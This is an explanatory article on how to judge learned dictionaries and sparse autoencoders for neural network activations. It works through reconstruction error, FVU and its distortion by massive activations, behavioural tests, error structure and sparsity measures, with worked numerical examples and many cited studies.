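# How to judge a learned dictionary of neural network activations: approximation, sparsity, distinct meanings and balanced use

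## What an activation dictionary is and why it is hard to judge

An activation dictionary is a list of directions that researchers learn from a neural network's activations to describe what the network represents at a given moment. An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer computes for one input, which in a language model is a token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers use the dictionary to rewrite that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, and they hope that each direction stands for one concept. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the area of AI research that studies how networks compute their outputs.

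Reading the numbers one at a time works badly because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. No short label fits it, so they look for concepts in directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across all the numbers in the layer. The further an activation extends along a concept's direction, the more of that concept it contains.

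### Concepts as directions

Several facts about the token "Canada" in a news story help to predict what comes next: the word names a country, the country is in North America, the surrounding text is in English, and the next word may complete a name such as Canada Goose. If each fact has its own direction, the activation for "Canada" is roughly a weighted sum of those directions. Real dictionaries contain such directions. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of directions extracted from language models, one entry responds to "Canada" and is active on 0.045% of tokens, about one in 2,200. When active, it raises the model's scores for "Goose", "Tire", "Scotia" and "Revenue" as the next token.

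A layer with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that concepts greatly outnumber dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks give the extra concepts directions that are nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have a great many of these. The usual measure of overlap between two directions is cosine similarity, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when the directions coincide. For directions drawn at random, its typical size shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) note in *SynthSAEBench*. With 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.016.

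Small overlaps still add up, because measuring the amount of "Canada" in an activation also picks up a little of every other concept present. The total error stays tolerable only if few concepts are present at once, which seems to be true of text. Peng and colleagues give the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", which involves only a handful of the enormous number of possible concepts: tennis, two players, a championship match, England and a lopsided result.

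Superposition is still a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. They also list representations that do not behave like sums of directions, and they treat the linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings. The Stanford AI Lab likewise warns that it is not obvious that an activation breaks down into a sum of interpretable pieces. A dictionary represents every activation as such a sum, so it will misdescribe anything a layer stores in another form.

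### How researchers obtain a dictionary

Written out, the model is

x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ + b, or for short x ≈ Σ cⱼdⱼ + b.

Here x is the activation, and d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary elements, also called atoms, latents or learned features. The coefficient cⱼ is the amount of element j used for this input, and b is a fixed offset. The elements and the offset are the same for every input, while the coefficients vary. The sum on the right is the reconstruction. An element "fires" on an input when its coefficient is not zero. By convention each element has length 1, so that the coefficient alone gives the amount.

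A dictionary usually has more elements than the layer has dimensions. For example, one that Neuronpedia lists for the language model Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 elements for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. There are then more unknowns than equations, so even with the dictionary fixed, infinitely many sets of coefficients can rebuild the same x. Dictionary learning therefore looks for a sparse set, in which almost all the coefficients are zero. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so practical methods approximate it.

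Researchers in signal and image processing worked on the problem long before anyone applied it to language models. In 2011, Skretting and Engan, in *Learned dictionaries for sparse image representation*, set out the classical form, sparse coding. For each x, one seeks the coefficients that minimise

(size of c) + γ‖x − Σ cⱼdⱼ‖²,

where "size" is either the number of non-zero coefficients or the sum of their absolute values, and γ sets how much a close fit is worth. A larger γ buys a closer fit with more elements. To learn the dictionary as well, classical methods alternate. They hold the elements fixed and find coefficients for the training examples, then improve the elements while holding fixed either the coefficients (a method called MOD) or only the choice of which coefficients are non-zero (K-SVD), and repeat. Finding the coefficients is the slow part, because every example needs its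 own search. That is bearable for small patches of an image. It is much less so for the 8 billion activations on which Bricken and colleagues trained.

Clustering is the extreme case. The k-means algorithm sorts activations into k groups and replaces each activation with the centre of its group, so every input uses exactly one element, with a coefficient of 1. This can be enough to separate a simple mixture of meanings. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (2023) used clustering to split a neuron that responded to both peacocks and vans into two separate vectors. But a single cluster centre has to represent everything about an input. To cover every combination of ten countries and ten kinds of text, k-means needs a hundred centres, while a dictionary that adds elements together could use twenty, one for each country and one for each kind of text.

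The sparse autoencoder (SAE), now the usual tool, replaces the search with a small neural network that has one hidden unit for each element. Its encoder computes all the coefficients in a single pass, and its decoder adds up the elements:

c = ReLU(W(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Σ cⱼdⱼ + b

The matrix W and the vector e are learned along with the elements, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder holds the dictionary. An L1-penalised SAE trains by minimising

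‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₘ|),

averaged over many activations, so that it pays for reconstruction error and also, at a price λ, for the total size of its coefficients. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and instead keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input, setting the rest to zero.

Penalizing the number of non-zero coefficients would be more direct than the L1 penalty, but as Barez and colleagues explain, small changes in a coefficient do not affect that number, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also fixes the length of the dictionary elements. Training could otherwise double the length of every element and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or increasing sparsity.

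Besides speed, there is another reason to use such a simple encoder. Bricken and colleagues worry that a stronger search might recover structure that the network itself cannot access. Because an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an ordinary layer of the network, it is less likely to do this, but it may also miss the best set of coefficients for a given dictionary.

### One activation, two exact explanations

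Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the offset b is zero, and the dictionary has three elements:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (0.6, 0.8)
- d₃ = (0, 1)

Suppose the layer computes x = (3, 4) for some input. This vector equals both 5·d₂ and 3·d₁ + 4·d₃, so we can't tell from x alone whether the input contained one concept at strength 5 or two concepts at strengths 3 and 4.

The ambiguity arises because d₂ equals 0.6·d₁ + 0.8·d₃, so any amount of d₂ can be replaced by a combination of d₁ and d₃. For example, 1.5·d₁ + 2.5·d₂ + 2·d₃ also gives (3, 4), so we need a rule for choosing the coefficients. Measuring x along each element separately doesn't solve the problem. The measurements are 3, 5 and 4, and using all of them as coefficients gives (6, 8), twice the activation.

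An illustration from Peng and colleagues fits these numbers if d₁ stands for "sidewalk", d₃ for "tree" and d₂ for both together. Someone who looks out every day at a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree" and save a word each time. But to describe a tree standing alone, they would have to say "sidewalktree" and add another new word, "nosidewalk", which cancels the saving. If the scenes vary enough, the separate words are the better vocabulary.

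They prove that sparsity identifies the right dictionary under certain conditions. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most K elements from some dictionary, different sums never coincide, and every combination of K elements appears in sufficient variety. Then no comparably well-behaved rival can describe all the activations exactly using fewer than K elements on every input. A rival with fewer elements in total must use at least 2K of them on some input, and a rival with the same total and the same limit of K per input is the same dictionary in a different order.

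These conditions are hard to meet, however. The three-element dictionary violates one of them, because 5·d₂ equals 3·d₁ + 4·d₃. Trained SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately. If two concepts always occur together in the data, no method can separate them, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Merged elements also appear in experiments with known features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used data built from pairs of a colour and a shape, such as green and circle, and the SAEs learned elements for the combinations. A comment under that post questions whether this is a mistake. The plane spanned by two directions has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the SAE's training data did not indicate which pair the experimenters had chosen.

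### Proxies for the true features

According to Cunningham and colleagues, a learned dictionary should contain an element that approximately matches each direction the network uses. If researchers had a list of those directions, the true features, they could judge a dictionary by comparing it with the list. But nobody has such a list for a real language model, and researchers train dictionaries to get one. The list may not even exist. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that researchers can compute a dictionary's true quality and check a score against it only with synthetic data, where the experimenter chooses the features in advance.

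Image researchers Skretting and Engan had earlier asked whether a dictionary's quality could be quantified at all, and said the question was not easy. One way to avoid it was to compare how well several dictionaries performed on a task such as image compression. That is reasonable when the dictionary is only a tool for the task, because its elements don't need to mean anything. Interpretability researchers want to understand the elements themselves, so a dictionary that reconstructed activations very well from meaningless elements would still be a failure.

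Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work but did not find a satisfactory one. They first tried preferring the dictionary that minimised the total information in the autoencoder and the data. This measure sometimes favoured runs that used hundreds of elements per input over sparser runs, because the denser runs had low reconstruction error, and it generally did not track how interpretable the elements seemed. They instead relied on a combination of reading the elements by hand, reconstruction error, how many elements fired and how often, and toy models with known features.

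Much of this judgment now relies on four criteria, each meant to detect a different fault. Approximation measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activation, and a poor match shows that the dictionary leaves out part of what the layer contains. Sparsity detects a dictionary that reconstructs the activation closely but needs too many elements per input for anyone to read the result as an explanation. Dominance, a stricter form of sparsity, measures whether a single element accounts for most of the reconstruction. The criterion of distinct meanings detects repetition, where several elements stand for the same thing and the dictionary therefore has fewer meanings than elements. Balanced use detects elements that never fire, which are wasted, and elements that fire on nearly every input, which provide little information about any particular one.

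A useless dictionary can easily pass most of these checks at once. For example, a dictionary could store every activation in the sample, scaled to length 1, as its own element. It would rebuild the sample perfectly, need only one element per input, and use all its elements equally often. It would fail only the check for distinct meanings, because thousands of stored activations for "Canada" would point in nearly the same direction.

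## Approximation: how closely the dictionary reproduces activations

The simplest measure of approximation is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², which is the squared length of the difference between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the earlier activation x = (3, 4) from the element d₃ = (0, 1) alone, as 4·d₃ = (0, 4). The error vector x − x̂ is (3, 0), so the squared error is 9.

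### Squared error and the variance of the activations

A squared error of 9 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations. If the activations were ten times as long, an equally good dictionary would have a squared error of 900. Raw squared errors are therefore useful mainly for comparing dictionaries of the same layer. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses them this way to compare a new type of SAE with existing ones at nearly equal L0 (the average number of non-zero coefficients per input). L0 must be similar because the error usually falls when more elements fire.

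To compare different layers or models, researchers divide by a reference error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide by the error that results from predicting the mean activation for every input. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation, and explained variance is 1 − FVU. FVU is 0 when the dictionary reproduces the activations exactly, 1 when it does only as well as predicting the mean, and above 1 when it does worse.

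Suppose a layer produces four activations: (3, 4), (5, 4), (3, 8) and (5, 8). Their mean is (4, 6), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 5, for a total of 20. A dictionary that reproduces the second number exactly but always gives 4 for the first has a squared error of 1 on each activation, or 4 in total. Its FVU is 4/20 = 0.2, and its explained variance is 80%.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the relative error ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖, which divides the length of the error by the length of the activation without subtracting the mean. For (3, 4) rebuilt as (0, 4), this is 3/5 = 0.6. Squaring it gives 0.36, the unexplained fraction of the squared length. Subtracting the mean makes a large difference for the four activations above. Their squared lengths add up to 228, so the same total error of 4 is less than 2% of the squared length but 20% of the variance.

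Even an FVU of zero does not determine which elements are the right ones, as we saw with the two exact explanations of (3, 4). A dictionary can explain nearly all the variance while recovering few of the true features.

### Cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction

Cosine similarity can compare an activation with its reconstruction as well as one element with another. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by both their lengths:

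cos = (x · x̂) / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

For (3, 4) and (0, 4), it is 16/(5 × 4) = 0.8.

There is an exact link between cosine and squared error when the reconstruction has the best possible length. Let u be a vector of length 1 in the direction of the reconstruction, and let a be the amount of it. The squared error is

‖x − a·u‖² = ‖x‖² − 2a(x · u) + a².

This is smallest when a = x · u, which equals ‖x‖ cos. Putting that value back in gives

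‖x‖² − (x · u)² = ‖x‖²(1 − cos²).

At the best scale, and without subtracting the mean, the unexplained fraction of the squared length is 1 − cos². In the example, this is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which agrees with 9/25. A high cosine can make a reconstruction seem closer than it is. A cosine of 0.9 leaves 19% unexplained, and even 0.99 leaves about 2%.

Cosine similarity ignores length. If the activation is (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (1.5, 2), they point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. But the squared error is 1.5² + 2² = 6.25, which leaves 25% of the activation's squared length unexplained. In general, if the reconstruction is r times as long as the activation, the unexplained fraction is 1 − 2r·cos + r², which equals 1 − cos² only when r = cos.

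SAEs with an L1 penalty make errors of length systematically, because training accepts some reconstruction error in exchange for smaller coefficients. Researchers call this shrinkage. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes an exact result for a dictionary whose elements are all at right angles. If the activation contains an amount a of some element, the best coefficient c minimises

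(a − c)² + λc,

and the solution is c = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. Every active coefficient is too small by the same λ/2 and adds (λ/2)² to the squared error. Weak concepts therefore lose a larger proportion of their strength than strong ones.

For example, with λ = 2 and a dictionary of only d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0, 1), the coefficients for x = (3, 4) are 2 and 3 instead of 3 and 4. The reconstruction (2, 3) leaves 8% of the squared length of x unexplained. Its cosine similarity with x is 0.998, so rescaling it to the best length would leave only 0.3% unexplained.

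Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs for shrinkage. They kept the dictionary and the choice of active elements fixed, and adjusted the coefficients to minimise the squared error. In ReLU SAEs, which are trained with the L1 penalty, the coefficients rose on average. In TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and did not tend upward. The correction closed only part of the gap in error between ReLU and TopK SAEs, so shrinkage was not the ReLU SAEs' only problem.

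A reconstruction can be shorter than the activation for reasons other than shrinkage. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. These SAEs have no L1 penalty, but their reconstructions were still about 10% shorter than the activations. Some shortening is expected in any imperfect reconstruction, because the best length is the activation's length times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. At a cosine of 0.9, the best reconstruction is 10% shorter than the activation.

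Cosine similarity and relative error also overstate the quality of a reconstruction when activations share a large mean. Suppose every activation is the sum of a constant vector of length 10 and a deviation of length 1 that is perpendicular to the constant, varies from input to input and averages to zero. The constant alone then has a cosine of 10/√101, or about 0.995, with every activation, and the length of its error is only about 10% of the activation's length. But the constant is the same for every input, so it explains none of the variance and its FVU is 1. FVU avoids the problem because it divides the squared error by the activations' variance around their mean.

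### When one direction holds most of the variance

Many language models have an activation component that is enormous on a few tokens and small on the rest. Subtracting the mean removes only what is the same for every input, so this component remains. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that it can make explained variance almost meaningless.

Massive activations are unusually large values in a few of a layer's dimensions at a few token positions, often at the start of a text. Early layers produce them, and they cause other positions to attend to the tokens that carry them. They are so large that they account for most of the variance in the activations. Delisle and Tan examined the middle layers of ten language models and found that the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for between 70% and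 99.9% of the variance. They trained TopK SAEs on these layers, with 64 active elements per token and four times as many dictionary elements as the layer has dimensions.

Their argument uses Pythagoras' theorem. Any error vector is the sum of a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the total squared error. The variance divides in the same way. If w₁ is the share of the variance that lies along PC1, then

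FVU = w₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (FVU outside PC1).

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost exactly, and the error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total. Ignoring that small term gives

FVU outside PC1 ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁).

Suppose the total variance is 100 units, with 90 of them along the first principal component (PC1). A dictionary that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and misses 3 of the other 10 units has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of only 3%, but it misses 30% of the variance outside PC1. The second figure is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the first because only 10% of the variance lies outside PC1.

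In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounted for 99.888% of the variance, so the factor was about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside PC1. The table gives the same figures for six of the models.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
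| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Excluding PC1 completely changes the order of the models. The Qwen SAEs have the lowest total FVU and the Gemma-2-9B SAEs have the highest, but outside PC1 the Qwen SAEs have the largest error.

The SAEs had still learned something about the activation outside PC1. Delisle and Tan compared them with a method that picks, for each token, the 64 most useful of the remaining principal components. That method left 36% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen, while the standard SAEs left 14% and 32% on the same data.

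#### Why the most important elements failed to recur

PC1 also distorts a common way of finding the elements that matter most to a model, which is to set one element's coefficient to zero and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. Delisle and Tan found that in five models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important elements by this measure reappeared in a second SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with 47–63% of all elements. They counted an element as reappearing if the second SAE had an element with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

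A TopK SAE can rebuild a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose PC1 is (1, 0) and the SAE has to rebuild (5.6, 0). One element along PC1 with a coefficient of 5.6 does this, but so do the elements (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), each with a coefficient of 10, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK training does not favor either solution, provided that both fit within the limit on active elements. Different seeds therefore produce different sets of partly aligned elements, which Delisle and Tan call tiles.

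The example also shows why tiles look so important. Removing one of the two elements leaves (2.8, 9.6) in place of (5.6, 0), a squared error of 100, because the second coordinates no longer cancel. Removing both leaves (0, 0), a squared error of only about 31. Delisle and Tan checked this explanation in four models by removing only the part of each top element that lay outside PC1. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole element.

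An L1 penalty would favour the single aligned element, because its coefficient is 5.6, while the pair's coefficients add up to 20. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. So although the penalty causes shrinkage, it also makes the choice of elements for PC1 much less arbitrary.

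#### Removing the component before training

Delisle and Tan's main remedy, which they call bypass, takes PC1 out of the SAE's task:

1. Find PC1 from the training activations, after subtracting their mean.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along PC1.
3. Train the SAE on what remains.
4. Add the PC1 part and the mean back to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model, which still needs them.

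In the models with the problem, the shared fraction of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from an FVU of 0.330 to 0.218, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. The improvement probably occurs because the bypass frees elements to represent the rest of the activation. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active elements on directions partly aligned with PC1.

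Bypass has an unfair advantage in this comparison because it stores the amount of PC1 as a 65th number, so Delisle and Tan retrained it with 63 active elements. It kept 99.4% of its gain on Qwen and 68–80% on three other models.

One suggestion for existing SAEs is to leave elements partly aligned with PC1 out of the importance ranking. This removed 0.7–3.9% of the active dictionary, and seeds shared 77.5–96% of the new top 50 elements.

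The benefits have limits. Across the whole dictionary, the shared fraction stayed between 44% and 68% with or without PC1. Automated descriptions of the most important elements became more accurate for GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen, but less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy in classifying texts by topic or sentiment with the top 20 elements changed by less than one percentage point.

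Not all published scores have this fault. In the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the error outside PC1 was only 1.02–1.05 times the total FVU. In the newer Gemma Scope 2 the typical ratio was 2.1, and in Qwen Scope it was 98.8 when Delisle and Tan included every token. The ratio depends heavily on how researchers prepare the activations. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activation to the same length, so the few enormous ones no longer dominate. One of those GPT-2 dictionaries had a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. For Qwen Scope, leaving out the longest 0.8% of activations lowered the ratio to about 1.03.

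The problem also varies by layer. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held 93–94% of the variance at two earlier layers but only 11% at the last one, where 96% of the top 50 elements were already shared. The problem also occurs outside language models. SAEs for DINOv2, an image model, had a total FVU of 0.013 but an FVU of 0.343 outside PC1.

Even after the researcher removes PC1, a dictionary's FVU can depend heavily on a small share of tokens, because it is an average weighted by size. In Qwen, 1.9% of tokens had massive activations, and their errors outside PC1 made up about a quarter of all the remaining error.

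### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

All these measures treat an error of a given size as equally bad in every direction, but a network may depend on some directions much more than others. To test how much the errors affect the network's predictions, researchers can run the network on some text, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and compare the new predictions with the original ones.

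The usual comparison uses the language model's loss, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. When Delisle and Tan inserted their standard SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.510 to 2.625, an increase of 0.115. With bypass, the increase was 0.065, or 44% less. The standard SAE for Gemma-2-9B raised the loss by 0.080, less than the standard Qwen SAE did, although the Gemma SAE's total FVU was 180 times as high.

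Loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can miss changes to the other probabilities. Suppose the next token after "Canada" is "Goose", and the model gives "Goose" a probability of 0.5, "Tire" 0.4 and "Scotia" 0.1. If the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of "Tire" and "Scotia", the loss on this token stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole lists of probabilities. Writing p for the original probabilities and q for the new ones, it is

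KL = Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero only if nothing changes. Here it is about 0.42.

#### How the baseline flatters "loss recovered"

To make a rise in loss easier to interpret, many papers convert it into a percentage:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with reconstruction) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is the loss after destroying the activation, often by replacing it with zeros. A higher baseline loss gives the same dictionary a higher score. If the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3 and the loss with zeros is 13, the SAE recovers (13 − 3.3)/(13 − 3.0) = 97%. If replacing the activation with its mean gives a loss of only 5, the same SAE recovers (5 − 3.3)/(5 − 3.0) = 85% against that baseline.

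Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million elements, recovered 98.2% of the loss against a baseline of zeros. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. They consider this equivalent amount of training a more natural measure than loss recovered. The rise in loss also avoids the baseline problem, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports it alongside loss recovered.

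Smaller reconstruction errors tend to degrade the model's predictions less. Gao and colleagues found that, for SAEs of the same type and L0 but different sizes, squared error predicted both the KL divergence and the rise in loss very consistently. The relationship differed between types, with TopK SAEs harming the model less than other kinds did at the same squared error. It also did not always hold when the researchers changed the number of active elements after training. Squared error is therefore a reasonable substitute for the behavioural test only when comparing SAEs of the same type.

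A reconstruction can also keep information that the network cannot use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs designed to keep information that a newly fitted linear readout can extract. Its guarantees do not extend to the network's own later layers, whose weights are fixed and may be unable to use the information in its new form. Checking whether they can use it requires inserting the reconstruction into the network.

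### Are the errors worse than random ones?

If an SAE's errors were random, replacing an activation with its reconstruction should do no more harm than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small in 2024 and found that the reconstructions did much more harm. For SAEs on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as for random changes of equal size. This suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something the network used.

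Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap between SAE errors and random changes of the same size but questioned the comparison. A random direction treats all dimensions alike, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Most of a random change may therefore fall in directions that barely affect the network's output. For a more realistic comparison, they kept the size the same but took the direction from the difference between two other real activations, or between two artificial ones with matching statistics. On average, these changes disrupted the output about as much as the SAE errors did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

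The reply counters the suggestion that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but the errors can still do damage. An error that does as much damage as a step between two real activations probably lies in directions the network uses, so a researcher can't dismiss it as noise.

Reconstructions may also lack some property that makes real activations robust. Moving a short distance from a real activation changes GPT-2's output very little, so each real activation sits on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by adding SAE elements. Matching the statistics and geometry of real combinations made these artificial activations behave more like real ones, but they still lacked the plateaus.

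### What the errors contain

An SAE might fail to reproduce part of an activation because it has not yet learned some concepts, in which case a larger dictionary should help, or because that part is not a sparse sum of directions. Gao and colleagues found a hint of the second explanation. The error fell smoothly as they enlarged their SAEs, and a curve fitted it much better if it levelled off above zero. They suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise or other kinds of structure.

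Engels and colleagues studied the error vectors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map to predict the error x − x̂ from the activation x, and tested it on held-out activations. If a direction v were at right angles to all of an SAE's elements, the error would contain all of x's component along v. That component is a linear function of x, so the map could predict it perfectly.

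The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vectors, depending on the SAE. A separate linear prediction of the error's squared length accounted for 70–95% of its variance. Shrinkage alone does not explain these results, because the cosine between the predicted error and the activation was about 0.5. If an SAE simply returned 90% of every activation x, its error would be exactly 0.1x and the cosine would be near 1.

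Larger dictionaries reduced the part of the error that the linear map could predict, but barely changed the rest. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active elements per token, the fitted curve for total FVU falls from roughly 31% with 16,000 elements to 22% with a million, and would level off at 18.6% with even larger dictionaries. The unpredictable error stayed at about 12% of the variance throughout. These limits are extrapolations, and in some other layers the unpredictable error fell slightly as the dictionaries grew.

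Further tests suggest that the two parts of the error differ in kind. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part had a higher FVU, 0.59 against 0.54, and its elements scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. This fits the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer concepts that lack their own dictionary element. The unpredictable part still affects the network's performance. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

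Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a search that chose the same number of dictionary elements more carefully. This reduced total FVU by 3–5% but barely changed the unpredictable error. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so particular activations seem to be hard to reconstruct.

### Approximation and combined effects

Researchers often use several elements together, for example to explain an answer or to steer a model, so they need to know whether the elements' individual effects add up. They may not, because the later layers of a network are not linear, even though a reconstruction is a sum. For example, two elements might each support the same answer so strongly that removing either one alone doesn't change it, but removing both does.

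Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the effects of individual dictionary elements on a language model's behaviour add up. For each prompt, they removed various combinations of the 16 elements with the largest coefficients from the activation and recorded a score for the behaviour, such as the language model's preference for the grammatically correct verb. They then fitted an additive model, which gives each element a fixed effect and sums the effects. The additivity residual is the fraction of the variation in the score that the additive model fails to explain, so a residual of 0.05 means that it explains 95% of the variation.

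They compared this additivity residual with FVU across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, on three kinds of behaviour. One test measured how often the additive model wrongly predicted whether removing a combination would raise or lower the score. These errors had correlations of −0.11 to −0.01 with FVU and 0.27 to 0.43 with the residual. Another test used the additive model to pick the best combination and measured how far the choice fell short of the true best. This shortfall had correlations of 0.01 to 0.03 with FVU and 0.20 to 0.24 with the residual. How well an SAE reconstructed a prompt's activation therefore barely predicted whether its elements' effects would add up.

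The experiment's design makes this result less surprising. Ma and colleagues removed elements from the original activation and left the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so the network could still use whatever the dictionary had failed to capture. The additivity residual also had an advantage, because it measures the errors of the same additive model whose mistakes it was meant to predict.

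## Sparsity: how few elements each input needs

A low reconstruction error is impressive only if few elements produced it, and sparsity measures how few elements each input needs.

The phrase "weight sparsity" can mean two things. Some researchers call the coefficients weights and use the phrase to mean that only a few coefficients are non-zero for each input. It can also describe the elements. An element is a list of numbers, one for each neuron in the layer, and it is sparse in this second sense if a few neurons account for most of it. In an element of length 1, the squares of the numbers add up to 1, so each square gives one neuron's share. The element d₁ = (1, 0) lies entirely on one neuron, while d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) is split 36% to 64% between two. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports these shares for a layer with 2,048 neurons. Among elements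 that fired on more than one input in 10,000, about 4% depended heavily on a single neuron, another 4% on up to ten, and the remaining 92% on many. The number of neurons in an element has little bearing on the length of an explanation, because an element can involve hundreds of neurons and still be the only one an input needs. The measures that follow apply to coefficients.

### Counting coefficients or adding them up

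L0 is the number of non-zero coefficients for an input, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values, which the L1 penalty uses.

For the activation x = (3, 4), the explanation 5·d₂ has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 5. The explanation 3·d₁ + 4·d₃ has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 7, so the single element is sparser by both measures. The third exact explanation, 1.5·d₁ + 2.5·d₂ + 2·d₃, has an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 6. An L1 penalty would therefore be lower for these three elements than for the pair, even though they have a higher L0.

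Researchers use the L1 penalty anyway because it is much easier to minimise than L0. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes it as the classical convex relaxation of L0. When the dictionary is fixed, the L1 problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

L0 counts every nonzero coefficient equally, however small. If an SAE rebuilds (3, 4) as 5·d₂ plus 0.001 of each of the other two elements, L0 rises from 1 to 3, even though d₂ still accounts for nearly all of the reconstruction. L1 barely changes, from 5 to 5.002. For this reason, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider L0 completely inappropriate for noisy data. Counting only coefficients above some threshold avoids the problem, but the result depends on the threshold.

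L1 has the opposite weakness, because it changes with scale. Multiplying every activation by ten also multiplies L1 by ten, even though the same elements fire in the same proportions. L1 also depends on the length of the elements. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore advises researchers to record how they normalise the elements.

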